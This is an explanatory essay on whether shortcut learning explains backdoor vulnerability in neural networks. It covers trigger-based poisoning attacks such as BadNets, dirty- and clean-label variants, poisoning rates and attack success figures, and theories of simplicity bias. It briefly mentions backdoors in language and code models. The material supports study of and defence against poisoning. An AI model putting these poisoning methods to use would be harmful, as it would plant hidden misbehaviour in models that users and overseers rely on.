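# Shortcut learning as an explanation of backdoor vulnerability in neural networks

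## Shortcuts, backdoors and the claim that links them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to solve its training task using an easy cue that happens to accompany the right answer, while neglecting the features that make the answer right. A backdoor is a behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Shortcuts usually arise by accident from quirks in the data, whereas backdoors usually come from an attacker who has deliberately tampered with the data. Many researchers nevertheless regard the trigger as an artificial shortcut and argue that the attack works for the same reason that ordinary shortcuts arise.

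### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and applies a simple non-linear operation to the result. The weights and the network's other adjustable numbers are its parameters, written θ. Training requires n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a loss function L, which is large when the network's output for xᵢ is far from yᵢ. The goal is the set of parameters with the lowest average loss:

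θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Nobody can find the parameters that exactly minimize the loss for a network of realistic size, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from random parameters and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Each step takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and moves them all slightly that way. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the examples a network currently gets wrong have the most influence on each step. A photograph of a truck labelled "bird" therefore has a large effect on the parameters.

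A feature is any property of the input that the network can compute and use in its decision, such as a bright pixel in one corner or the outline of a wing. The formula above includes the labels but not the reasons for them, so if two features predict the labels equally well in the training set, using either will lower the loss, even if only one is relevant to the task.

### Core features, spurious cues and shortcuts

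In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the stars and moons were moved.

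Shape is the core feature here, the property that makes the label correct; some authors call it the causal feature. Position is a spurious cue, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make it correct. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, so it works on data like the training data and fails when the cue no longer matches the label. An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because it is usually a random sample of the same collection and contains the same coincidences. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a network can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

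Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, not on how strongly the cue correlates with the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task, even if the correlation is perfect. Its running example is classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to recognize the bird, but would be a core feature if the task were to recognize the habitat.

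The standard example of a natural shortcut, one that arises from ordinary data without an attacker, is the cow on the beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Those are single pictures, but they also measured the effect on images from wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at camera sites it had seen in training and 41.04% at new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but a gap remained, so the scenery cannot be the whole explanation.

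Texture is a second popular example of a shortcut. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, blended the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a standard convolutional network labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this example in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the blending spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an unfair advantage over shape. When they removed one kind of information at a time, the same type of network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% with local shape scrambled. With a modern training recipe, the second figure rose to 62%. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one wins, but not how much a network depends on that cue in ordinary pictures. This distinction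 matters for backdoors because an image with a trigger also puts two cues in conflict.

### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack in its modern form. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it does well on test data the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer wants a network that passes this check but still misbehaves on demand.

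Their first demonstration used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added training images with one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark, and gave these images a wrong label of their choice. The bright pixels are the trigger, and the chosen label is the target label. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one, the error on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the target label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4, and this worked more than 99% of the time.

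They then backdoored a network trained on photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. They also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

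Two numbers describe the outcome of such an attack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. It leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway; in the notation of Tsipras and colleagues, with T(x) for the input x after the addition of the trigger and f for the trained network, it is

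ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label | true label ≠ target label ]

A third number, the poisoning rate, describes the effort: it is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs used throughout this literature, illustrates these quantities. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes. Suppose an attacker picks 500 training images that show no bird, puts a square of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". The poisoning rate is 1%, and the square takes up 9 of the 1,024 pixels in each poisoned image. The "bird" class now contains 5,000 images of birds without a square and 500 images of other things with one. The square is rare, with a coverage of 1%, but every training image that contains it is labelled "bird", so its predictivity (its reliability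 as a sign of the label) is perfect.

To measure the ASR, one adds the square to the 9,000 test images that show no bird. If the network calls 8,550 of them birds, the ASR is 95%. Clean accuracy comes from the untouched test images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, report 93.65% for a common network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and a backdoored network has to stay close to that to escape notice. They test poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, so 1% is a middling dose. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found about 75 images, or 0.15%, to be enough. (Percentages in this field need some care. Tsipras and colleagues state most of theirs as a share of the target class, where 6% means 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set.)

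The network can lower its loss on the 500 altered images in more than one way. It could memorize them one by one, and then nothing it learned would make it respond to a square on a new picture. Or it could learn that a square means "bird", which would be a backdoor because the rule also applies to new pictures.

The CIFAR-10 example is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned images carry wrong labels. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so a person inspecting the data sees nothing wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, treats these as the two main families and notes that dirty-label poison is often easier to detect. Dirty-label attacks are also much easier to make work. When Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned,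 the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. Their explanation is that a network that can already recognize a bird by its appearance gains little from learning the trigger. When they first distorted the images slightly to make them harder to recognize, 75 poisoned images were enough to push the ASR above 50% for half the classes. The distorted images also had a high loss throughout training when they removed the trigger, which means that the network was classifying them by the trigger.

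### The account in three claims

The shortcut account of backdoors comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Networks prefer easy cues. Where several features fit the labels, training tends to settle on the one that is easiest to extract and use.
2. A trigger is an easy cue.
3. Therefore a trigger overrides the core features when both are present.

"Prefer" is shorthand for a tendency of the training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". They add that nobody can yet say in general which solutions are easy, because this depends on the architecture, the data, the loss and the optimizer together. Proofs exist for small cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data with a linear spurious cue and a nonlinear core feature, which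 is whether two binary inputs differ. The spurious cue suppresses the core feature, and is certain to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The poisoned CIFAR-10 set does not meet that condition, since most of the images labelled "bird" have no square.

Tsipras and colleagues offer the most direct support for the premise that triggers are easy to learn, since they call the trigger "easier-to-learn" and built their attack on that idea. But their first attempt failed because the same trigger had little effect when added to undistorted images of birds. The trigger's effect therefore depends on how easy it is to learn compared with the core features of the images that carry it.

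*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) states the strong form of the conclusion, that the network learns to send triggered inputs to the target label whatever else they contain. In the paper's geometric account, the network's inner layers map each input to a point in a feature space, and the trigger shifts that point in a particular direction, into a region where every input receives the target label. Any other change to the input that produces a similar shift will activate the same backdoor.

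The argument relies heavily on its "therefore", because both premises concern what a network learns during training, while the conclusion concerns what it does afterwards, when the trigger points to one label and the object to another. A network might learn the trigger easily and still give it little weight when the two conflict. The trigger also cannot have replaced the core features entirely, because clean accuracy would then collapse. The strong form of the conclusion does not fit the BadNets variant in which the trigger moved every digit's label up by one, because the network must still recognise a 3 to answer 4.

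Authors assert the link more often than they test it. *Be Persistent* (2024), a paper on a common remedy for shortcuts, describes it as an informal but "commonly believed" idea. Some authors now apply the idea in reverse. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines models that process computer code and finds that some ordinary tokens act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. It describes these "natural backdoors" as a form of shortcut learning from clean but biased data.

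### Two further questions

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, where a trigger can be an identical patch of pixels in a fixed place. Text has no exact equivalent. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes many natural shortcuts. For instance, models that must judge whether one sentence contradicts another tend to answer "contradiction" when the input contains a word such as "no" or "never". The paper also describes backdoor attacks on language models as the insertion of easy patterns that serve as shortcuts. But its examples of triggers range from a pair of quotation marks to the style of a whole passage, and a style is not obviously as easy to learn as a patch of pixels. Whether shortcut learning explains backdoors in text models is therefore a separate question.

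The other question is whether a model with less capacity, meaning one that can fit less, would be safer. Gu and colleagues explained backdoors by imagining two networks, one that does the intended task and one that detects the trigger. The attacker must fit both into the single network the customer specified. This suggests that a backdoor needs spare capacity, which a smaller model should have less of. The shortcut account suggests otherwise, because even a small model should learn an easy cue. Surveys of natural shortcuts disagree about the effect of model size. Du and colleagues conclude that smaller language models are more prone to spurious patterns, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that very large models are more susceptible, because they can memorize the examples that the shortcut gets wrong instead of learning the core feature.

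## What makes a cue easy, and why training favours easy cues

The shortcut account of backdoors assumes that training tends to settle on the easiest feature that fits the labels. "Easy" has to mean something other than "informative" here, because if networks simply favoured the most reliable sign of the label, ease would add nothing to the explanation. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 set, for example, every image with a square is labelled "bird", and that reliability alone might explain why a network learns the square.

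### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate this reliability, which they call predictivity, from availability, or how easily a model can extract a feature from the input and use it. To vary one while holding the other fixed, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a spurious cue z_s.

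The generator first picks a label y, which is +1 or −1. It then draws both numbers from normal distributions with variance 1, centred on yμ_c and yμ_s, so that each number tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The larger μ is, the less the classes overlap and the more reliable the sign of the number becomes:

predictivity of feature i = Pr[ sign(zᵢ) = y ] = ½ (1 + erf(μᵢ/√2))

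Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. A μ of 1.28 yields a predictivity of 0.9. Finally the generator hides the two numbers in an input x with 100 dimensions:

x = α_c w_c z_c + α_s w_s z_s

Each w is a random direction of length 1. Each α is an amplification, which sets how strongly the feature shows up in the input. Increasing it is like repeating a pattern in a picture or raising the pattern's contrast. Hermann and colleagues expected availability to depend on both amplification and nesting, which means passing the feature through a random network before adding it to the input. The more layers that network has, the more a model must undo to recover the feature. Neither amplification nor nesting changes how well the feature predicts the label.

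The two numbers are correlated within each class, so the best possible classifier makes some use of both, and using the cue is not a mistake in itself. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure the excess:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

They calculate reliance from a grid of 900 test points that covers the combinations of z_c and z_s. Reliance is how much the decisions follow the sign of the cue minus how much they follow the sign of the core feature, on a scale from −1 to +1. For a cue with a predictivity of 0.85 and a core feature with 0.9, the formulas imply that the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the cue.

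They trained fully connected networks on 3,200 examples, with the core predictivity at 0.9 and the cue's predictivity at that level or below. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification they preferred the cue even when it was less predictive. An amplification ratio of 64 was enough to produce a bias towards a cue with a predictivity of 0.85. Nesting had a similar effect, in that networks favoured a shallow feature over a deeply nested one. (The bias also grew with the depth of the network, which bears on whether smaller models are safer.)

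Enlarging a cue in a picture amplifies it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, on pictures of a circle and a square, in which the circle's colour encoded the cue and the square's colour encoded the core feature. When the two colours predicted the label equally well, enlarging the circle increased the network's bias towards it. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even though its colour predicted the label less reliably. The researchers suggest that this is why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object does. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or removing the background's colour each made the network rely more on the bird.

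The backdoor trigger in the CIFAR-10 example is a square that covers less than 1% of the image. If it is an easy cue, the reason must be something other than its size, such as its contrast or that it looks the same and appears in the same place every time.

### A simple feature can beat a better one

Simplicity is one part of availability. An earlier paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), defines a feature's simplicity by the shape of the boundary needed to classify with it. A feature is as simple as possible when a single threshold separates the classes, and less simple when the classes alternate in bands along it, because the boundary then needs more pieces. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest features that fit the labels.

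Their most telling experiment made the simple feature less accurate than the complex ones. Each example had 50 coordinates. In one, a single threshold separated the classes, but added noise limited any threshold to 95% accuracy. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in seven bands, and a boundary with six pieces could classify every example correctly. Networks trained without the noisy coordinate reached 100% accuracy on test data, so they could learn the bands.

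With the noisy coordinate present, test accuracy fell to between 94.0% and 94.9%. To find out which coordinates the networks were using, Shah and colleagues replaced some with random values. Doing this to all 49 banded coordinates made almost no difference, while doing it to the noisy one reduced accuracy to chance. The networks had relied on the noisy coordinate even though each of the other 49 was a perfect feature. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not help. Training accuracy was over 98%, above the 95% that the noisy coordinate alone allows, so the networks must have fitted many of the remaining examples in a way that did not carry over to new data.

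Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, always pairing the same digit with the same vehicle. Four standard networks trained on these images classified them entirely by the digit, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

These artificial data sets were designed to make the difference in simplicity as large as possible, so they show how extreme the bias can be rather than how strong it usually is.

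### Why easy cues come first

Gradient descent learns amplified features faster. Suppose a model has one weight w for each feature and outputs the sum of the terms wαz, where α is the amplification of feature z. A training step changes w in proportion to αz, because the gradient contains the number that w multiplies. The output multiplies that change by α again, so the feature's contribution grows at a rate proportional to α². Doubling the amplification therefore makes the model learn the feature four times as fast.

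Predictivity enters as well, because examples where the cue disagrees with the label push its weight the other way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a compact condition for a linear model with a perfectly predictive core feature of strength β_c and a cue of strength β_s that matches the label in a share p of the examples. The model shows simplicity bias when

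β_s (2p − 1) > β_c

The two sides are the initial pushes on the two weights. To get the larger push, a cue that matches the label 95% of the time needs to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and one that matches 75% of the time needs to be twice as strong.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) extends this reasoning to whole networks. It is a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a training step on input x changes the network's output on input x′. Over a training set it forms a square table of numbers, and the eigenvectors of that table are patterns of output across the examples that training corrects independently of one another. (For a continuous distribution of inputs, the patterns are called eigenfunctions.) Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, and with a squared-error loss and a small learning rate η, the error along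 a pattern after t steps is

error(t) = error(0) · exp(−ηλt)

Suppose ηλ is 0.5 for the pattern that matches an easy cue and 0.05 for the pattern that matches the core feature. After ten steps, the error along the easy pattern is exp(−5), or about 0.7% of its original size, while about 61% of the error along the other pattern remains. If training stopped at this point, the network would have learned the cue almost completely but the core feature only partly.

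But the slow pattern reaches the same 0.7% after a hundred steps. The formula explains the order in which patterns are learned, but does not by itself explain why a fully trained network still depends on the cue. One reason is that classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, under which examples the network already classifies confidently have little influence on later steps. Once the network uses the easy cue to classify most examples confidently, little is left to make it learn the core feature.

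Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to work out which networks should be biased. They proved that a linear network, one without non-linear operations between its layers, is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. A two-layer network with ReLU units, the usual non-linear operation, is biased towards whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. With predictivities of 0.85 for the cue and 0.9 for the core feature, the network favours the cue once the cue's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and very little scatter within each class, and it replaces the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the features also first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than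 for its size.

How easy a cue is also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimizer that learns different features at more even rates. The training images were handwritten digits with one extra pixel as a spurious cue, much like the trigger in the first BadNets experiment. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and SGD's simplicity bias helped it beat Muon, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright and SGD concentrated on that pixel.

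### What recent theory proves

Three recent analyses try to connect ease of learning with the behaviour of the trained model. They simplify different parts of the problem.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, assume a linear network and data that fall into round clusters. Most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious cue matches the label, and a few belong to clusters of exceptions. Their first result is that directions pointing towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. A second result concerns the network after training with a squared-error loss. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

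π_k m_k / (S + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and S is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that two clusters with the cue hold 45% of the data each, two clusters of exceptions hold 5% each, and all the centres are one unit from the origin. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 for the large clusters and 0.09 for the small ones, and no amount of further training will change that. With a variance of 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98. The lasting preference comes from scatter. When examples vary a lot within clusters, a linear model cannot fit them all, and the common ones dominate the compromise.

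This also resolves an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found linear networks to be unbiased. They assumed almost no scatter, and in that case this formula gives nearly equal weights.

Lim and colleagues extend the idea to real networks with a measure of availability, the degree to which a set of labels lines up with the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel. For a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of birds and of celebrities, the shortcut labels lined up better than the true ones. In handwritten digits with a patch in one corner, availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to a 7-by-7 square. They acknowledge that learning speed is an imperfect guide to influence, because moving a cluster's centre further out raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

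*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses the whole of ordinary SGD training on a non-linear network. Each input has d numbers. The core feature is whether the first two differ, and the cue is the third. The proof assumes that the share of exceptions, where the cue disagrees with the label, shrinks towards zero as d grows. Under this assumption, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough training for the network to learn the core feature if the cue were absent.

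The network comes to rely on the cue because it starts learning the cue faster. The third number correlates with the label by itself, so any weight on it immediately lowers the loss. The first two numbers are useless separately, and a unit benefits from one only to the extent that it already has weight on the other. The growth of both features compounds at first, but the constant push that starts it is about √d times smaller for the core feature. As the cue grows, the network becomes confident about most of the examples, so they stop contributing to the updates and the core feature almost stops growing.

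The outcome is different if the share of exceptions stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the core feature eventually caught up. The network never unlearned the cue, and its units split into one group that used the cue and another that used the core feature. In a simplified analysis of a single unit, the core feature grows at a rate of 2ε(1−ε)·ln((1−ε)/ε), where ε is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so a cue with few exceptions still delays the core feature for a long time.

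In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) return to linear models, but with cues that have many dimensions, like the background of a photograph. They assume that inputs follow a normal distribution, that the label is a linear function of the core part of the input plus noise, and that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. To measure dependence on the cue, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the blue background, and calculate how much the prediction still varies with the original label.

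With more examples than dimensions and no penalty on large weights, the model's dependence on the cue averages exactly zero. It appears once training includes such a penalty, which is often added because it can improve accuracy on new data. They derive a formula for the size of this dependence and an upper bound that rises with the largest eigenvalue of the cue's covariance matrix. They define a simple cue as one that varies mostly along a few directions, which makes that eigenvalue large. An upper bound cannot show that a simpler cue always attracts more reliance, so they also tested the idea on photographs of boats and trucks. When they made the backgrounds vary more evenly across directions, the dependence on the background fell.

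They also proved that, with enough examples, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where dependence on the cue is positive and rising. A practitioner who tunes a model for test accuracy will therefore choose some reliance on the cue. (They show further that a model with far more parameters than examples behaves as though it had such a penalty even when it has none.)

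### Large margins or kernel eigenvalues

A rival explanation also rests on a preference for small weights. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training. In many tasks the core feature determines the label completely, so a network could reach zero loss without any shortcut. Simplicity bias therefore doesn't explain why the network keeps using the cue as training goes on.

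Their explanation uses the margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by the model's output. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the cue is ten times as large as the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on the cue has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The cue indicates the wrong label for some examples, but with enough irrelevant dimensions the model can fit those through their random noise with only a small increase in its weights.

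Puli and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions. The core feature always agreed with the label, while the cue was ten times as large and agreed 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but on test data where the cue agreed only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. They proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature if the cue is large enough, there are enough dimensions, and the cue disagrees with the label in few enough training examples. They also proved that a linear model with the same margin on every example uses only the core feature, provided there are more examples than dimensions.

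This suggests changing the loss to discourage large margins. Four such losses were tested on three standard data sets, using worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. It rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on the waterbirds photographs, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on a set of online comments.

Shah and colleagues had found evidence against a preference for large margins. They proved that a two-layer network can rely on a simple feature even when also using a more complex one would give a larger margin. However, their theorem describes the network after a small, fixed number of training steps, so Puli and colleagues could reply that it too is about early training.

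Lim and colleagues tested the margin explanation more directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes a suspected cause to see whether the effect survives. For one of the four losses, which penalizes the square of the model's output, they proved that as the penalty becomes very strong, the boundary between the classes approaches the one given by squared-error loss. That boundary still tilts towards the cue when the clusters have scatter. In a small ReLU network trained on four clusters in two dimensions, suppressing large margins also moved the boundary only as far as the squared-error solution. They conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of the tilt.

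The theorems on the two sides are compatible because they make different assumptions about the core feature. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the core feature exactly equals the label, so a model can achieve equal margins by using it alone, and a squared-error loss would find that solution too. Lim and colleagues let the core feature vary within each class, so the model cannot achieve equal margins and the frequent cue helps to reduce the error. Real core features, such as a bird's appearance, do vary. The partial improvement on the waterbirds photographs is what one would expect if both causes contributed.

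The question of why a network would learn a shortcut when the core feature already predicts every training label arises mainly in clean-label backdoor attacks. In a dirty-label attack, the core feature of a poisoned image conflicts with its assigned label, so a network that relied on that feature alone could never reach zero training loss.

### Whether "easy" is circular

To explain which features networks learn first, and which cues become shortcuts, by how easy they are, we need a measure of ease that does not depend on observing what the network learns. If "easy" just means "learned first", then "networks learn easy features first" is true by definition and explains nothing. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, stress that not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut, and an account based on ease should predict which ones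 will.

Several of the measures above meet this requirement. Hermann and colleagues set amplification, nesting and object size themselves before training began. The number of pieces in a boundary, used by Shah and colleagues, and the covariance eigenvalue, used by Bombari and Mondelli, are both properties of the data. The kernel's eigenvalues are a less clear case. They determine learning speed by definition, but for a very wide network one can calculate them before training, so they yield a prediction that could fail. Lim and colleagues' comparison on real photographs is weaker evidence, because they chose the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions. Their experiment with patches of different sizes does not have this problem.

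Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a measure that applies to any feature. They treat learning as compression and suppose that a network settles on the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

A rule's total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits needed on each training example because its predictions are imperfect. A simple cue takes few bits to describe but needs extra bits on every example, so it should have the shorter total on small data sets and the longer one on large data sets. Suppose a cue takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a core feature that predicts perfectly takes 1,000 bits to describe. The totals are equal at 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples, and with more examples the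 core feature has the shorter total.

To estimate how much information it takes to describe a rule, they trained a network on data in which only one feature carried information about the label and recorded how quickly it learned. They then predicted the data set size at which a network trained on all the features together would switch from relying on one feature to relying on another. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, with colour as a simple cue and a set of watermarks as a complex one. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

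This measure is based on learning speed, so it does not explain why networks learn some features quickly. It is not circular, because it uses the speed measured in one experiment to predict the result of another. A feature that networks learned quickly on its own could have lost to another feature when both were available.

The same arithmetic suggests why a rare trigger might be worth learning. Suppose a network that relies only on the object gives "bird" a probability of 1% for each of the 500 poisoned images. Encoding each wrong label then takes about 6.6 bits, or 3,300 bits in all, and a rule about the square would save nearly all of them. However, Marty and colleagues did not study backdoors. Each of their candidate rules uses a single feature throughout, whereas a backdoored network has to use the square on a few images and the object on all the others.

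## In what sense a backdoor trigger is a shortcut

A network that tells landbirds from waterbirds by the background can apply one rule to every photograph, whereas a backdoored network needs a separate rule for images with the trigger. The shortcut explanation attributes both behaviors to the same preference for easy cues, but it fits some attacks better than others.

### The case for the comparison

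The square in the poisoned CIFAR-10 set predicts the label perfectly and looks the same every time, while birds differ in pose, colour and size. Lim and colleagues showed that this kind of variation keeps a linear model from fitting every example.

A trigger does not have to be identical in every image. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for triggers among the everyday objects in ImageNet and Open Images, two large collections of photographs. They counted how often each pair of objects appears together and picked objects that often appear with many others. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of guitars, skateboards and motorcycles. Giving all the pictures with jeans the same wrong label turns jeans into a trigger. Networks trained on photographs relabelled this way behaved like networks trained on pictures that researchers had staged for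 the purpose, even though jeans vary a good deal between pictures.

A trigger also fits the formal definition of a shortcut in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which counts any correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature as spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Poisoning deliberately distorts data collection. The attacker adds a feature f_adv to the inputs and creates a correlation with the label, written c(f_adv, f_target), that does not exist in the world.

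By this definition, any trigger that a network relies on is a shortcut, but the definition doesn't specify why the network relies on it. Every image with the square is labeled "bird", yet the Pearson correlation between the square and that label is only 0.29, because 5,000 of the 5,500 images labeled "bird" have no square. By comparison, the correlation between background and label is 0.90 if landbirds and waterbirds are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs.

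### An exception to the core feature

A network that looked only at the background in those photographs would get 95% of the training labels right, so the background can stand in for the bird. The square can't replace the object in this way, because it accounts for only 500 labels (1% of the training set and about 9% of the enlarged "bird" class). A network that used only the square would get at most 11% of the labels right, no more than one that always answered "bird".

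The same arithmetic gives the highest training accuracy that a network could reach with the cue alone, or with the core feature alone, in four kinds of training set:

| Training set | Cue alone | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds, background matches in 95% | 95% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, square on 500 mislabelled images (dirty-label) | 11% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, square on 500 correctly labelled birds (clean-label) | 11% | 100% |
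| CIFAR-10, an easy pattern for each class on every image | 100% | 100% |

The dirty-label attack is the only case in which the core feature cannot fit all the labels. The trigger and the core feature point to different labels on every poisoned image, so the network has to learn an exception.

This also changes which feature training favors when the cue and the core feature disagree. In the 5% of bird photographs with the wrong background, the label matches the bird, so those examples push the network away from the cue. The disagreements in the poisoned set are the 500 images with a square. Their labels match the square, so they train the network to follow the trigger instead of the core feature.

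The premises of the shortcut account do not by themselves imply that the trigger will override the core features. In a dirty-label attack the labels fill that gap without any help from a preference for easy cues. What ease may still explain is why the network fits the 500 images by means of the square instead of memorizing them one at a time. The trigger is then competing with memorization more than with the core feature. (The network also needs room for the exception, which is where the rival explanation from spare capacity comes in.)

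A stricter definition of a spurious feature picks up the same difference. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, compares environments, such as training and deployment. It calls a feature Z spurious if its relation to the label Y changes between environments, and it requires a core feature C whose relation to the label stays the same:

P(Y | Z, training) ≠ P(Y | Z, deployment)

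P(Y | C, training) = P(Y | C, deployment)

The square meets the first condition because it appears with the label "bird" in training but can appear with any class in deployment. The second condition fails slightly, because 500 of the 45,000 training images that show no bird are labeled "bird". The chance of that label for such an image is therefore 1.1% in training and zero in deployment. This difference grows with the poisoning rate. In a clean-label attack, the second condition holds exactly because the attacker leaves every label correct.

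### Clean-label attacks

A clean-label trigger indicates the same class as the core feature in every training image that carries it, as a natural shortcut usually does. The network is therefore never trained on an image where the two conflict. If it follows the trigger over the core feature in deployment, the cause must be how it weighs the two features, which the shortcut account aims to explain.

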